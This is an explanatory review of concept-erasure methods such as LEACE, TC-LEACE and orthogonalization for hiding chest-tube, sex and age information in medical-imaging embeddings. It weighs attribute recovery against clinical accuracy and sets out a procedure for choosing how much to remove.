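Reliable tube labels are rare. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used automatic labels for NIH X-rays without pneumothorax, and found that the labels had missed a tube in three of the five images they checked by eye. The experiment by He and colleagues instead used CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 X-rays taken between 2010 and 2020 at Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts had outlined the tubes. In *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports*, Feng, Azzollini and colleagues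 (2025) warn that models trained on data from a single hospital may not work as well elsewhere. These X-rays were not in the documented pretraining data of the three foundation models in the experiment.

### What the diagnosis reveals by itself

The numbers of X-rays with and without each condition show how closely tubes and pneumothorax go together:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
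| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Pneumothorax appears on 88% of the X-rays with a chest tube and 11% of those without one. He and colleagues call the difference between these rates β, which is about 0.77 here. It would be 0 if the disease were equally common in both groups, and 1 if everyone with a tube had the disease and nobody else did.

Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about whether the patient has a tube. Guessing "tube" for every patient with pneumothorax gives an AUC of 0.5 + β/2, or 0.886, without any embedding. No method can prevent this inference if the recipient is meant to learn the diagnosis. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) shows how easily researchers can mistake such inference for a leak. On two datasets, filling in a missing attribute from a person's other attributes was more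 accurate than three published attacks that also used a trained model's output.

To measure what the embedding reveals about tube status beyond the diagnosis, He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis. They calculated a probe's AUC for tube status separately among X-rays with and without pneumothorax, then averaged the two, weighting each by its number of pairs, to get a measure called conditional recovery. The diagnosis alone scores 0.5 on this measure because it is the same for both patients in every pair.

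An ordinary probe's AUC reflects both the diagnosis and any other information about the tube in the embedding. If the AUC exceeds 0.886, the embedding must reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does. A lower AUC doesn't show that the embedding is safe, because erasure can weaken the information that comes from the diagnosis and still leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

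### Why a linear method can't hide the tube both ways

He and colleagues proved that when β is not zero, an embedding can't do all of the following:

- hide the attribute from linear probes in the whole population;
- hide it from linear probes within each diagnosis group;
- let a linear model detect the disease.

The proof compares average scores. Suppose a linear clinical model scores patients with pneumothorax d higher on average than patients without it, and that within each diagnosis group, patients with and without a tube have the same average score. Since 88% of patients with a tube have pneumothorax, their average is 0.88d above the average for patients without pneumothorax. The average for patients without a tube is only 0.11d above that baseline. The two groups therefore differ by 0.77d, or βd.

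Hiding the tube from every linear probe in the whole population requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, d must be zero, so the model gives sick and healthy patients the same average score. If the tube is hidden and the model still separates sick from healthy patients on average, then patients with and without a tube must have different averages in at least one diagnosis group, and a linear probe can use that difference to detect the tube within that group.

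An invented embedding of two numbers shows what LEACE does in this situation. The first number is 1 for patients with pneumothorax, and the second is 1 for patients with a tube. On average, patients with a tube are 0.77 higher on the first number and 1 higher on the second. LEACE removes that combined difference, which leaves linear models with only one useful quantity, the first number minus 0.77 times the second:

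| Patient | Original embedding | What remains after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax, no tube | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | (1, 0) | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | (0, 1) | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax, tube | (1, 1) | 0.23 |

The average scores for patients with and without a tube are now both 0.11, so a linear probe for tubes fails across the whole population. But among patients with pneumothorax, those with a tube score 0.23 and those without score 1, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can still tell who has a tube. The disease is also harder to detect in patients with a tube, because their score of 0.23 is close to a healthy patient's score of 0.

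A more powerful eraser would not avoid the conflict. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if no possible probe can detect the attribute in an embedding across the whole population, and the embedding still contains information about the disease, then the attribute must be detectable within at least one diagnosis group. This is closely related to the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates.

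Even if an attribute and a disease are not associated, an embedding that hides the attribute across the whole population may still reveal it once the diagnosis is known. Suppose the attribute and the disease are independent coin tosses, and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out the attribute exactly.

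### Which comparisons lose accuracy

The pneumothorax AUC is based on pairs of patients, one with a pneumothorax and one healthy. LEACE mainly affects the pairs in which only one patient has a chest tube. In most of these, the patient with the pneumothorax has the tube, consistent with the association between the two, but in a few the healthy patient has it.

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the disease is equally easy to detect with and without a tube, then after complete linear erasure

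AUC for pairs that follow the association = Φ((1 − β)Δ ÷ √2)

AUC for reversed pairs = Φ((1 + β)Δ ÷ √2)

Δ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of sick and healthy patients in the same tube group. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With a Δ of 1.5, the AUC within each tube group is Φ(1.06), or 0.86. To equalise the overall averages, LEACE must lower the scores of all patients with a tube by βΔ, about 1.16 standard deviations. For pairs that follow the association, the distance between the averages shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.35, and the AUC falls to 0.60. For reversed pairs, the distance grows to about 2.66 and the AUC rises to 0.97.

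The gain hardly makes up for the loss because so few healthy patients have a tube. In 39% of the pairs in CANDID-PTX, only the patient with the collapsed lung has a tube, while in 0.6% only the healthy patient does. In nearly all the rest, neither patient has one. With these proportions, the overall AUC in the example would fall from 0.86 to about 0.76.

### What LEACE did to RAD-DINO's embeddings

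He and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn. They fitted LEACE and the clinical models on one part of the remaining patients and trained the probes on another part, a quarter of the size. For conditional recovery, they also gave the probes the true diagnosis. These are the results for RAD-DINO:

| Measure | Original AUC | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 |
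| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Tube status, ordinary recovery | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Tube status, conditional recovery | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Tube status, conditional recovery with a linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 |

Erasing chest-tube status reduced the linear clinical model's discrimination by 43% and the neural network's by 5%. Conditional recovery fell by only 27% of its distance from chance, compared with 67% for linear probes.

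The neural network probably kept its accuracy because it could still detect tubes and undo the shift in those patients' scores. After LEACE, the linear model's pneumothorax score predicted tube status poorly, with an AUC of 0.569, while the neural network's score predicted it with an AUC of 0.880, almost as well as the true diagnosis. LEACE kept linear models from using the link between tubes and pneumothorax but did not remove it.

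These embeddings would have passed two common privacy checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the patients used to fit LEACE, as it always does. The ordinary probe scored 0.804 on new patients, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. That 0.804 probably underestimates the risk, since a clinical network that wasn't trained to find tubes scored 0.880 at detecting them. The conditional score of 0.771 (95% confidence interval 0.744 to 0.797) shows that the embeddings still reveal tube status beyond what the diagnosis does. When He and colleagues shuffled the probes' training labels within each diagnosis group, 97.5% of the resulting scores were below about 0.58.

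Some of the clinical accuracy that LEACE removed was not useful, because it came from detecting the chest tube rather than the collapsed lung. The original linear model's pneumothorax score predicted tubes with an AUC of 0.909, higher than a perfect pneumothorax diagnosis would have achieved. The model ranked treated cases, which had a tube, above healthy patients without one 94.9% of the time, compared with 88.6% for untreated cases. After LEACE, these figures fell to 61.4% and 80.8%, so the model became better at detecting untreated cases than treated ones.

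A hospital that wants to find patients who still need treatment should therefore pay most attention to the fall from 0.886 to 0.808. That is a 20% loss in the linear model's discrimination, less than half the loss in the overall figure, but it is still substantial and affects the patients in the greatest danger.

The results were similar for DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. Their linear clinical AUCs fell by about 0.17, and conditional recovery with neural probes was still 0.723 and 0.731, respectively.

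### Erasing within each diagnosis

Most patients with a chest tube have pneumothorax and most others don't, so much of the average difference that LEACE removes between the two groups comes from the disease. Erasing tube status therefore also removes signs of pneumothorax.

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), an alternative from He and colleagues, measures the difference a tube makes separately among patients with and without pneumothorax, then removes both differences using the same whitening and projection as LEACE. In the invented embedding above, the difference is (0, 1) in both diagnosis groups, so the method erases the tube information and leaves the pneumothorax number unchanged.

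Fitting the method requires patients with known diagnoses and tube status. One formula then edits every new embedding without using either label. Among the patients used for fitting, those with and without a tube have the same average edited embedding within each diagnosis group. By design, the method keeps the overall association between tubes and pneumothorax, so its aim is closer to equal error rates than to demographic parity.

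| RAD-DINO measure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Untreated pneumothorax, linear model | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube status, ordinary recovery | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube status, conditional recovery | 0.771 | 0.767 |

With TC-LEACE, the linear model lost 10% of its discrimination instead of 43%, and conditional recovery stayed about the same. Discrimination also improved on untreated cases, where neither patient in a pair has a tube, so the method did more than restore the shortcut. An ordinary probe would make TC-LEACE look less private than LEACE, because the probe also counts what can be inferred about tube status from the diagnosis.

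The choice matters much less for neural networks. TC-LEACE improved their clinical AUC by only 0.006, and a conditional recovery of 0.767 is still high. He and colleagues don't offer a nonlinear version. They recommend access restrictions or data-use agreements where recipients might use nonlinear probes.

The small number of X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax also limited the method. Each time, He and colleagues had only about 100 of them from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Among new patients without pneumothorax, a linear probe recovered tube status slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). This group's 170 X-rays with a tube account for just over half of the pairs used to compute the conditional score, because there are so many X-rays with neither a tube nor pneumothorax to compare them with.

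Fitting the eraser on the same embeddings the hospital releases avoids part of this problem. In that test, linear probes scored close to 0.5 in both diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, and conditional recovery with a neural probe was 0.655, versus 0.740 after LEACE. This would suit a hospital that shares a fixed collection and has labels for all of it, but it wouldn't help with scans that arrive later. He and colleagues did not report clinical accuracy for this version.

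They also tried the linear method from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which is designed to keep the information a task needs. Linear models retrained after this method gave results within 0.009 of those retrained after LEACE. Both methods remove the same direction, so they leave the same information for a linear model trained afterwards.

### When orthogonalization makes tubes easier to find

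Orthogonalization, which subtracts from each embedding what the patient's recorded attributes predict, did worse than leaving the embeddings alone. These are the conditional recovery scores for a neural probe:

| Foundation model | Original | After orthogonalization | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.067 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.066 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.142 |

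Suppose an embedding is a single number, 1 for patients with pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the number doesn't depend on whether they have a chest tube. But patients with a tube average 0.77 higher because more of them have pneumothorax, so orthogonalization subtracts 0.77 from each of their numbers. Patients with pneumothorax and a tube end up at 0.23, while those with pneumothorax and no tube stay at 1. The correction has therefore made the embedding differ by tube status among patients with the same diagnosis.

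*LEACE* proves that, when the attribute is available for every patient, this subtraction is, apart from a constant shift, the smallest edit that removes the linear link. The smallest edit therefore doesn't guarantee more privacy. If the association were weak, the subtraction would add much less information, so the increases here don't mean that correcting embeddings for age or sex would do as much harm.

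### Correcting the scores instead

A hospital that only wants to stop its own model from relying on tubes may not need to edit the embeddings. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained pneumothorax classifiers on CheXpert images selected so that 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a tube and 75% of the others didn't. When tested on the same two kinds of pairs, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.995 on pairs that followed the association and 0.226 on reversed pairs, where it usually gave a patient with a tube but no pneumothorax a higher score than a patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

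Kina and Petersen then adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without a tube, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. This brought both AUCs to about 0.73. The network hadn't changed, so it must already have contained useful signs of pneumothorax that its original scores obscured.

The adjustment had a less even effect on classifiers trained on frozen embeddings. With MedImageInsight, the AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.731 on pairs that followed the association and rose from 0.640 to 0.895 on reversed pairs. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as they had after LEACE. The test set had only 100 images, and most of the tube labels came from another classifier, so the exact figures are uncertain.

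The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a tube, which the treating hospital can usually find out easily. But it leaves the embeddings unchanged, so it doesn't make it any harder for a recipient to recover tube status from them.

### Estimating the cost before erasing anything

He and colleagues' formula can estimate how much accuracy LEACE will cost a linear model, using only the original embeddings:

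1. Train a linear clinical model and measure its AUC among patients with the attribute, then among patients without it.
2. Convert each AUC into a separation Δ, which is √2 times the inverse of Φ.
3. Use the disease rates in the two groups to calculate the shift that would make their average scores equal.
4. Calculate the new AUC for pairs that cross the two groups, and weight each kind of pair by how common it is.

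One medical example provides only one value of β, so the researchers tested the estimate on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". They used embeddings from four general-purpose models and 85 pairs of labels, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. The association between the paired labels ranged from almost zero to 0.68 (for smiling and high cheekbones).

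The estimates were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the loss from cross-group pairs. Predictions from the size of β alone were off by 0.014 and explained 41% to 53%. The average loss was only 0.011 to 0.014, so the estimate is most useful for identifying the few pairs with a large loss.

The estimated loss was too high on the chest X-rays. For RAD-DINO, the predicted loss from cross-group pairs was 0.146 and the measured loss was 0.128. For BiomedCLIP, the figures were 0.139 and 0.110. LEACE only partly equalised the averages among new patients, so the loss was smaller than the formula predicts. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, because they can recover information that linear models can't.

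Nonlinear erasers also perform poorly when the information they should keep is closely related to what they remove. *MANCE* (2026) tested its own eraser on CelebA, allowing at most one percentage point of damage to the five labels most strongly correlated with the erased one. The eraser stayed within this limit for 19 of 40 attributes, while Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, did so for two.

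Most demographic attributes have a much weaker link to disease than chest tubes do. In Brown and colleagues' CheXpert data, for example, β for race and an enlarged heart is only 0.08. If a linear model starts with an AUC of 0.86 within each group, the formula gives these results after complete linear erasure:

| Attribute and disease | β | Pairs that follow the association | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
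| Race and enlarged heart | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Age and a disease affecting 30% of older and 10% of younger patients | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chest tube and pneumothorax | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

In the age example, with equal numbers of older and younger patients, the overall AUC would fall by only about 0.02, because the gains on reversed pairs offset part of the loss.

TC-LEACE helps less when the association is weak. Among the third of CelebA pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two thirds of the linear model's loss on cross-group pairs. Among the third with the weakest associations, it did worse than LEACE by less than 0.001, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

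## The cases compared on one scale

Five of the seven main experiments report enough AUCs to compare attribute recovery and clinical performance on one scale. The share of attribute recovery removed ranges from under 1% to over 98%, and the share of clinical discrimination lost ranges from almost nothing to 43%. Much of this spread comes from the choice of probe, clinical model and attribute rather than the quality of the removal method. A large drop in recovery with a small clinical loss is therefore only weak evidence that a method offers a good trade-off.

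### The two shares side by side

Both shares are relative to chance, an AUC of 0.5, and the chest-tube rows use conditional recovery.

| Study and embedding | Attribute and method | Probe | Recovery removed | Clinical discrimination lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, hospital notes | Gender, adversary during pretraining | Neural network | 12% | 0.4% |
| Weber and colleagues, CXR Foundation Model | Sex, orthogonalization | Linear | 98.5% | 3.8% |
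| Zheng and colleagues, lung CT | Sex, adversarial autoencoder | Linear | 66% | None or 12%, depending on the baseline |
| Askari and Golnari, RAD-DINO | Sex, LEACE | Linear | 63% | About 4% |
| Askari and Golnari, RAD-DINO | Sex, LEACE | Neural network | 0.8% | About 4% |
| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP | Sex, LEACE | Linear | 84% | About 9% |
| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP | Sex, LEACE | Neural network | 29% | About 9% |
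| He and colleagues, RAD-DINO | Chest tube, LEACE | Linear | 67% | 43% linear, 5% neural network |
| He and colleagues, RAD-DINO | Chest tube, LEACE | Better of linear and neural | 27% | 43% linear, 5% neural network |
| He and colleagues, RAD-DINO | Chest tube, TC-LEACE | Linear | 61% | 10% linear, 4% neural network |
| He and colleagues, RAD-DINO | Chest tube, TC-LEACE | Better of linear and neural | 28% | 10% linear, 4% neural network |

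The lung CT study has two clinical entries because the original embeddings were a poor baseline. With the widest layer as the baseline instead, the loss was 12% for predicting cancer within one year and 8% for predicting it within two years.

The figures are less precise than they look. Weber and colleagues trained each model from ten random starts, and the sex probe's AUC after correction had a standard deviation of 0.031, equivalent to 6 percentage points of the share removed. The average clinical AUC fell by 0.011 with correction, but it varied by 0.005 before correction and by 0.009 after. The chest-tube result is more certain. The 95% interval for the linear model's AUC loss corresponds to 39% to 47% of its discrimination, although the interval excludes variation from retraining the models.

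Two experiments don't fit in the table. Minot and colleagues scored their classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, unlike AUC, depends on the cutoff between yes and no. Their lightest deletion greatly reduced gender recovery with almost no loss in clinical performance, much like the table's better rows, but longer training might have restored some of the gender recovery.

Brown and colleagues measured how well age could be recovered as an error in years. Their networks could have the same age error but differ greatly in unfairness, so even two exact shares would not have shown which network treated patients more equally.

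### One edit, four answers

He and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear models on both sides of the comparison, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters. The table gives the percentage points of tube recovery that LEACE removed for each percentage point of pneumothorax discrimination lost:

| | Linear clinical model (43% lost) | Neural clinical model (5% lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (67% removed) | 1.6 | 13 |
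| Better of linear and neural probe (27% removed) | 0.6 | 5 |

All four numbers describe the same edited embeddings. LEACE is guaranteed to hide the attribute only from linear models, and it reduces clinical accuracy mainly in linear models too. Pairing a linear probe with a neural clinical model therefore shows the most protection and the least loss of accuracy. With a neural probe and a linear clinical model, the same edit seems to give too little protection to justify the lost accuracy.

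The 98.5% from Weber and colleagues and the 66% from Zheng and colleagues both come from linear probes, and the clinical models in both cases are also linear. Each paper therefore uses the same type of model for both measurements, but the results apply only to a recipient who never trains anything more flexible than a linear model.

The gap between linear and neural probes appears in face photographs as well as X-rays. When He and colleagues applied LEACE to the CelebA face photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new people, depending on the model, and neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. Among photographs with the same task label, LEACE removed only 3% to 9% of recovery.

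The scores also depend on whether the correction was fitted using the test patients. Weber and colleagues did this, as did Askari and Golnari, but He and colleagues kept the test patients separate in their main test. For a neural probe on RAD-DINO, fitting on the released embeddings instead raised the share of conditional recovery removed from 28% to 36% with LEACE, and from under 30% to 59% with TC-LEACE. This difference in testing probably explains some of the gaps between rows in the main table.

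### How closely the attribute follows the disease

LEACE reduced the clinical models' discrimination by about 4% in one RAD-DINO experiment and by up to 43% in the other. The experiment with the smaller loss removed more attributes, but those attributes are much less strongly linked to the chest findings than chest tubes are to a collapsed lung.

CelebA allows a cleaner comparison because the method and the photographs stay the same while the link between the predicted label and the erased attribute varies. In the third of label pairs with the strongest links, linear models lost 0.031 to 0.039 of AUC through comparisons between people who differed on the erased attribute. That is almost three times the average over all label pairs. Neural networks lost at most about 0.003 on the same strongly linked pairs.

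The clinical share therefore depends on the test patients as well as the embedding. In Sharma's matching test on chest X-rays, simple projection and LEACE both lowered AUC at every network depth, but most of the loss disappeared among patients matched on age. A hospital whose sick and healthy patients are of similar ages could apply the same edit, hide age just as thoroughly, and record almost no clinical loss.

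Removing several attributes at once makes the cases even harder to compare. The table lists the 4% loss on RAD-DINO next to sex, but that loss came from removing sex, race and age together. Most of it probably came from removing age, which lowered AUC much more than removing sex did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. The neural probe's recovery fell by 46% for age, compared with 0.8% for sex. Weber and colleagues removed the same three attributes together, and Zheng and colleagues removed sex and age, so their clinical losses can't be attributed to removing sex alone either.

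### Removing a direction or shrinking the whole embedding

LEACE hides chest-tube status by removing one direction, while Zheng and colleagues' autoencoder compresses the whole embedding. With ten numbers in its narrow layer, the autoencoder reduced linear recovery of sex by 95%, close to what orthogonalization achieved on chest X-rays. But it also lost 84% of the discrimination for one-year cancer that it had at its widest setting, while orthogonalization lost 3.8% on the clinical tasks it was tested on.

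The two losses aren't directly comparable because the tasks and embeddings differ, but compression probably caused much of the autoencoder's clinical loss at narrow widths.

Removing one direction reduces clinical accuracy less, partly because it can leave a good deal of information about the protected attribute in the embedding. Sharma's simple projection on PAPILA, a small set of retinal photographs, removed the direction separating patients under 60 from older ones. A linear probe could still predict age in years, though the share of the variation in age that it explained fell from 0.65 to 0.19 with the retinal model RETFound and from 0.34 to 0.09 with DINOv2. LEACE fitted to age in years reduced this share to zero. A researcher who had tested only the two age groups would have overestimated how much age information the projection removed.

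The chest-drain shortcut may also be spread over several directions. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an automated agent scored a model's internal features by how clearly they responded to tubes, drains and lines, and 24 features scored at least 8 out of 10. A correction built on a subspace of agent-labelled features could match training on balanced data.

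A narrow layer could in principle hide these other traces too, because losing dimensions and adding noise affects every model that uses the output. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this with a neural probe.

### Why the ratio misleads

Dividing the recovery removed by the clinical loss gives a misleading ranking of the methods, because the highest ratio in the main table, about 34, belongs to an adversary that Zhang and colleagues judged insufficient. It left a new probe with 88% of its original ability to recover gender. The ratio is about 26 for orthogonalization, and for LEACE on RAD-DINO it is about 17 with the linear probe and 0.2 with the neural one.

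That score is high only because the clinical loss is close to zero. The average AUC fell from 0.784 to 0.783, but both figures are rounded, so the true difference could be anything from just above 0 to just under 0.002. The ratio could therefore be anywhere above about 17. With the CheSS embeddings on CheXpert, the average clinical AUC rose after orthogonalization, which makes the ratio negative and meaningless.

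The two shares also start from different AUCs. Sex probes often start near 1, where even a large relative increase in errors barely changes the AUC, while most clinical models here start between 0.7 and 0.92. When the AUC of the neural probe for sex on RAD-DINO fell from 0.998 to 0.994, the share of recovery removed was only 0.8%, although the probe went from misordering 2 in every 1,000 pairs of patients to misordering 6.

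Another measure of the change is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this distance can be calculated from the AUC, as in the formula for estimating how much clinical accuracy is lost with LEACE.

| Change in AUC | Share of distance from 0.5 lost | Share of separation lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, RAD-DINO, neural probe: 0.998 → 0.994 | 0.8% | 13% |
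| Sex, lung CT, linear probe: 0.999 → 0.669 | 66% | 86% |
| One-year cancer, lung CT: 0.952 → 0.897 | 12% | 24% |
| Tube status, same diagnosis: 0.870 → 0.771 | 27% | 34% |
| Pneumothorax, linear model: 0.907 → 0.731 | 43% | 53% |
| Average chest finding, RAD-DINO: 0.77 → 0.76 | 4% | 4% |

The two columns match for the average chest finding and differ most for AUCs near 1, and neither is the single correct measure. The choice of scale therefore changes how the removal of protected-attribute information compares with the loss of clinical accuracy. On the lung CT scans, it doubles the apparent clinical loss.

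When an attribute is strongly linked to the diagnosis, even 0.5 is a questionable zero point, because the diagnosis alone allows a better guess. With 0.5 as the zero point, LEACE removed 30% of ordinary tube recovery and TC-LEACE removed 18%, but they removed almost the same share of conditional recovery.

Averages can hide larger losses for individual findings. With the CXR Foundation Model, the average clinical loss of 3.8% combines losses of 10% for "No Finding", 6% for lung opacity and 2% for an enlarged heart with a tiny gain for pneumonia. For CheSS on MIMIC, Weber and colleagues report almost no change in the average AUC, but discrimination fell 9% for "No Finding" and rose 17% for a miscellaneous group of pleural abnormalities.

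The linear pneumothorax model's overall loss of 43% likewise combines different losses for two groups of patients. The loss was 75% for patients whose collapsed lung already had a tube and 20% for those whose lung did not, both measured against healthy patients without a tube. The overall figure would change at a hospital where a different proportion of patients with a collapsed lung had a tube before the X-ray.

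Accuracy is a poor measure of clinical loss when the disease is rare. Zheng and colleagues reported unchanged accuracy, which would mean a clinical loss of zero, but a model that found no cancers would have had almost the same accuracy.

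## Choosing how much to remove

The right debiasing strength depends on why the developer wants to remove the attribute, so the two shares alone aren't enough to choose it. Hiding a patient's sex from people who receive the embeddings requires removing nearly all the information about it, while making a diagnostic model miss disease equally often in men and women may not require removing any.

### What the removal is for

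| Purpose | Measurement that decides | When the right strength is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the attribute from recipients | Conditional recovery by the best available probe, on new patients | The embedding reveals no more than the diagnosis does |
| Stop a model from using a shortcut | Errors among patients for whom the clue is misleading | The errors don't depend on how strongly the model encodes the attribute, or the link is real and will persist |
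| Even out errors between groups | Each group's detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use | The gaps are already small, or new thresholds or more data would close them |

When the purpose is to hide the attribute, the developer has to plan for a capable recipient. He et al. assume that an attacker already knows the attribute for some of the released patients and can train any kind of model on those patients' edited embeddings. The developer should therefore train probes the same way and give them the true diagnosis. Clinical accuracy doesn't affect how much information must be removed, only whether the edited embeddings are still worth sharing.

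A probe can't show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Age could be recovered equally well from Brown and colleagues' networks, yet their fairness differed greatly. Detecting a shortcut requires measuring how the model performs when the clue fails, as with a collapsed lung that has no chest tube yet. Jones and colleagues describe three ways in which an attribute can become a clue: the disease may be more common in one group, it may look different there, or doctors may label it differently. Their proof implies that removal can help only if the attribute is a clue in the training data but not where the model will be used. For example, removing age may help elsewhere if older patients have more effusions in the training data only because of how a hospital selected its images. But if older patients really do have more effusions, including at the next hospital, removing age discards useful information.

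Labelling differences are the hardest to detect. If doctors overlook a disease in one group, the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. A model that repeats those mistakes scores well, so removing the attribute appears to reduce accuracy even when it improves the diagnoses.

Developers who want to even out errors between groups can compare error rates directly, without a probe. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) took this approach with networks that detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They trained the networks against an adversary that predicted ethnicity, then measured how much detection and false-alarm rates varied between ethnic groups. In later patients from Oxford, where the training data came from, the standard deviation of the detection rate across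 groups fell from 0.039 to 0.022. At three other English hospital groups it fell by only 0.001. AUC changed by no more than 0.010 anywhere, so debiasing had little effect on overall accuracy.

### A procedure

1. **Set the limits first.** Before training anything, the developer writes down the largest acceptable fall in clinical AUC and the lowest acceptable detection rate in any group. If the purpose is hiding, the highest acceptable probe score belongs on the list too. Limits chosen after the results are in can be adjusted to fit them.

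2. **Estimate the cost.** He and colleagues' formula does this for linear models. For any yes-or-no classifier, Zhao and Gordon's minimum for the two groups' combined error rates applies after complete removal. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use a version that also covers partial removal, by subtracting the difference in how often the model flags each group. With disease rates of 30% and 10%, the minimum is 20 percentage points after complete removal, but only 5 if the model may still flag the first group 15 points more often.

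3. **Sweep the strength, starting at zero.** The zero setting should use the same network and the same care in training as the others. Otherwise a poorly fitted baseline can make debiasing look free, as it did with the lung CT embeddings. Training against shuffled labels shows how much damage comes from the procedure itself.

4. **Train several new probes at each strength.** Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks with up to two hidden layers. They trained the probes on data reserved for that purpose and kept the highest score.

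5. **Test every clinical task the embeddings will serve.** *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) found that representations trained with one task in mind became much less fair on tasks unrelated to it. On a health dataset, some of them led to larger differences in how often a model flagged each group than representations with no debiasing.

6. **Choose a new threshold at each strength, then compare groups.** The comparison should cover detection, false alarms and calibration. An old threshold can hide the harm. On one set of income data, Parikh and colleagues' strongest removal gave a gap in error rates of 0.40 at a threshold chosen for the edited model, but 0.06 at the default of 0.5. The model flagged so few people at 0.5 that it had little opportunity to treat them differently.

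7. **Confirm the choice on untouched patients.** The patients used to pick the strength will make it look better than it is.

### The procedure applied to lung CT

Zheng and colleagues published enough results from their lung CT sweep to try the procedure. Their best AUC for predicting one-year cancer was 0.952, at a width of 700. A developer who had set a tolerance of 0.03 would accept any width with a cancer AUC of at least 0.922, which leaves 700 and 600. Of these, 600 removes more information about sex, with an AUC of 0.685 for predicting it.

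Other tolerances lead to other widths:

| Largest acceptable fall in cancer AUC | Narrowest acceptable width | Cancer AUC | Sex AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | 0.952 | 0.691 |
| 0.03 | 600 | 0.928 | 0.685 |
| 0.06 | 500 | 0.897 | 0.669 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 0.853 | 0.644 |
| 0.22 | 100 | 0.732 | 0.581 |

Suppose the embeddings will go to other institutions, and the developer also requires an AUC for sex below 0.60. The width must then be 100 or less, where the AUC for cancer is at most 0.732 and the model has lost at least 49% of its discrimination. No width meets both limits. At an intermediate width of 300, the model is too inaccurate for the clinic and the embeddings still reveal too much about sex. The developer would do better to try another method, restrict who can use the embeddings, or share only the cancer predictions.

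Even a width of 600 is hard to defend. Compared with 700, it lowers the AUC for cancer by 0.024 and the AUC for sex by 0.006, so a probe misorders about six more of every 1,000 male–female pairs. The tolerance is an upper limit that a developer need not reach. Neither width hides a patient's sex, so a developer might as well use 700, which predicts cancer more accurately.

The choice is also less certain than it looks in the table. With the same tolerance of 0.03 for two-year cancer, a width of 500 would miss the cutoff by only 0.001, which is far less than the sampling error. That cutoff may itself be too low, because the AUC for cancer was still rising at a width of 700. The sex scores also come only from linear probes.

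The sweep does not include the figures needed to choose how much to remove for the other two purposes. Zheng and colleagues reported gaps in detection only for a width of 500 and did not report calibration by group.

### The case against complete removal

Petersen and colleagues argued in 2023 that medical models should not be required to hide patients' demographic groups, because hiding them can itself make a model unfair to patients. Their objection is broader than that of Agmon and colleagues, who wanted to keep gender because it helps prediction.

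They distinguish two versions of the goal. One, marginal invariance, means that embeddings have the same distribution in every group. A breast cancer model built on such embeddings would have to flag men and women equally often, which would be absurd. They accept equal flagging when a hospital is allocating scarce resources, but usually not in diagnosis.

Class-conditional invariance requires matching distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE works toward this by matching averages. Class-conditional invariance allows for different disease rates and gives equal error rates, but it conflicts with calibration. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their age. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients are sick, then 63% of older patients with the sign have the disease, compared with 31% of younger ones. An embedding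 that records only the sign satisfies class-conditional invariance, but a model using only that embedding must give everyone with the sign the same risk. With equal numbers of older and younger patients, the best single estimate is 50%, which is too low for older patients and too high for younger ones.

Petersen and colleagues also point out that breast or fat tissue can obscure part of a scan and make it harder to read. A good model should be less confident about patients with such scans. Forcing the groups' embeddings to match removes that difference in confidence as well.

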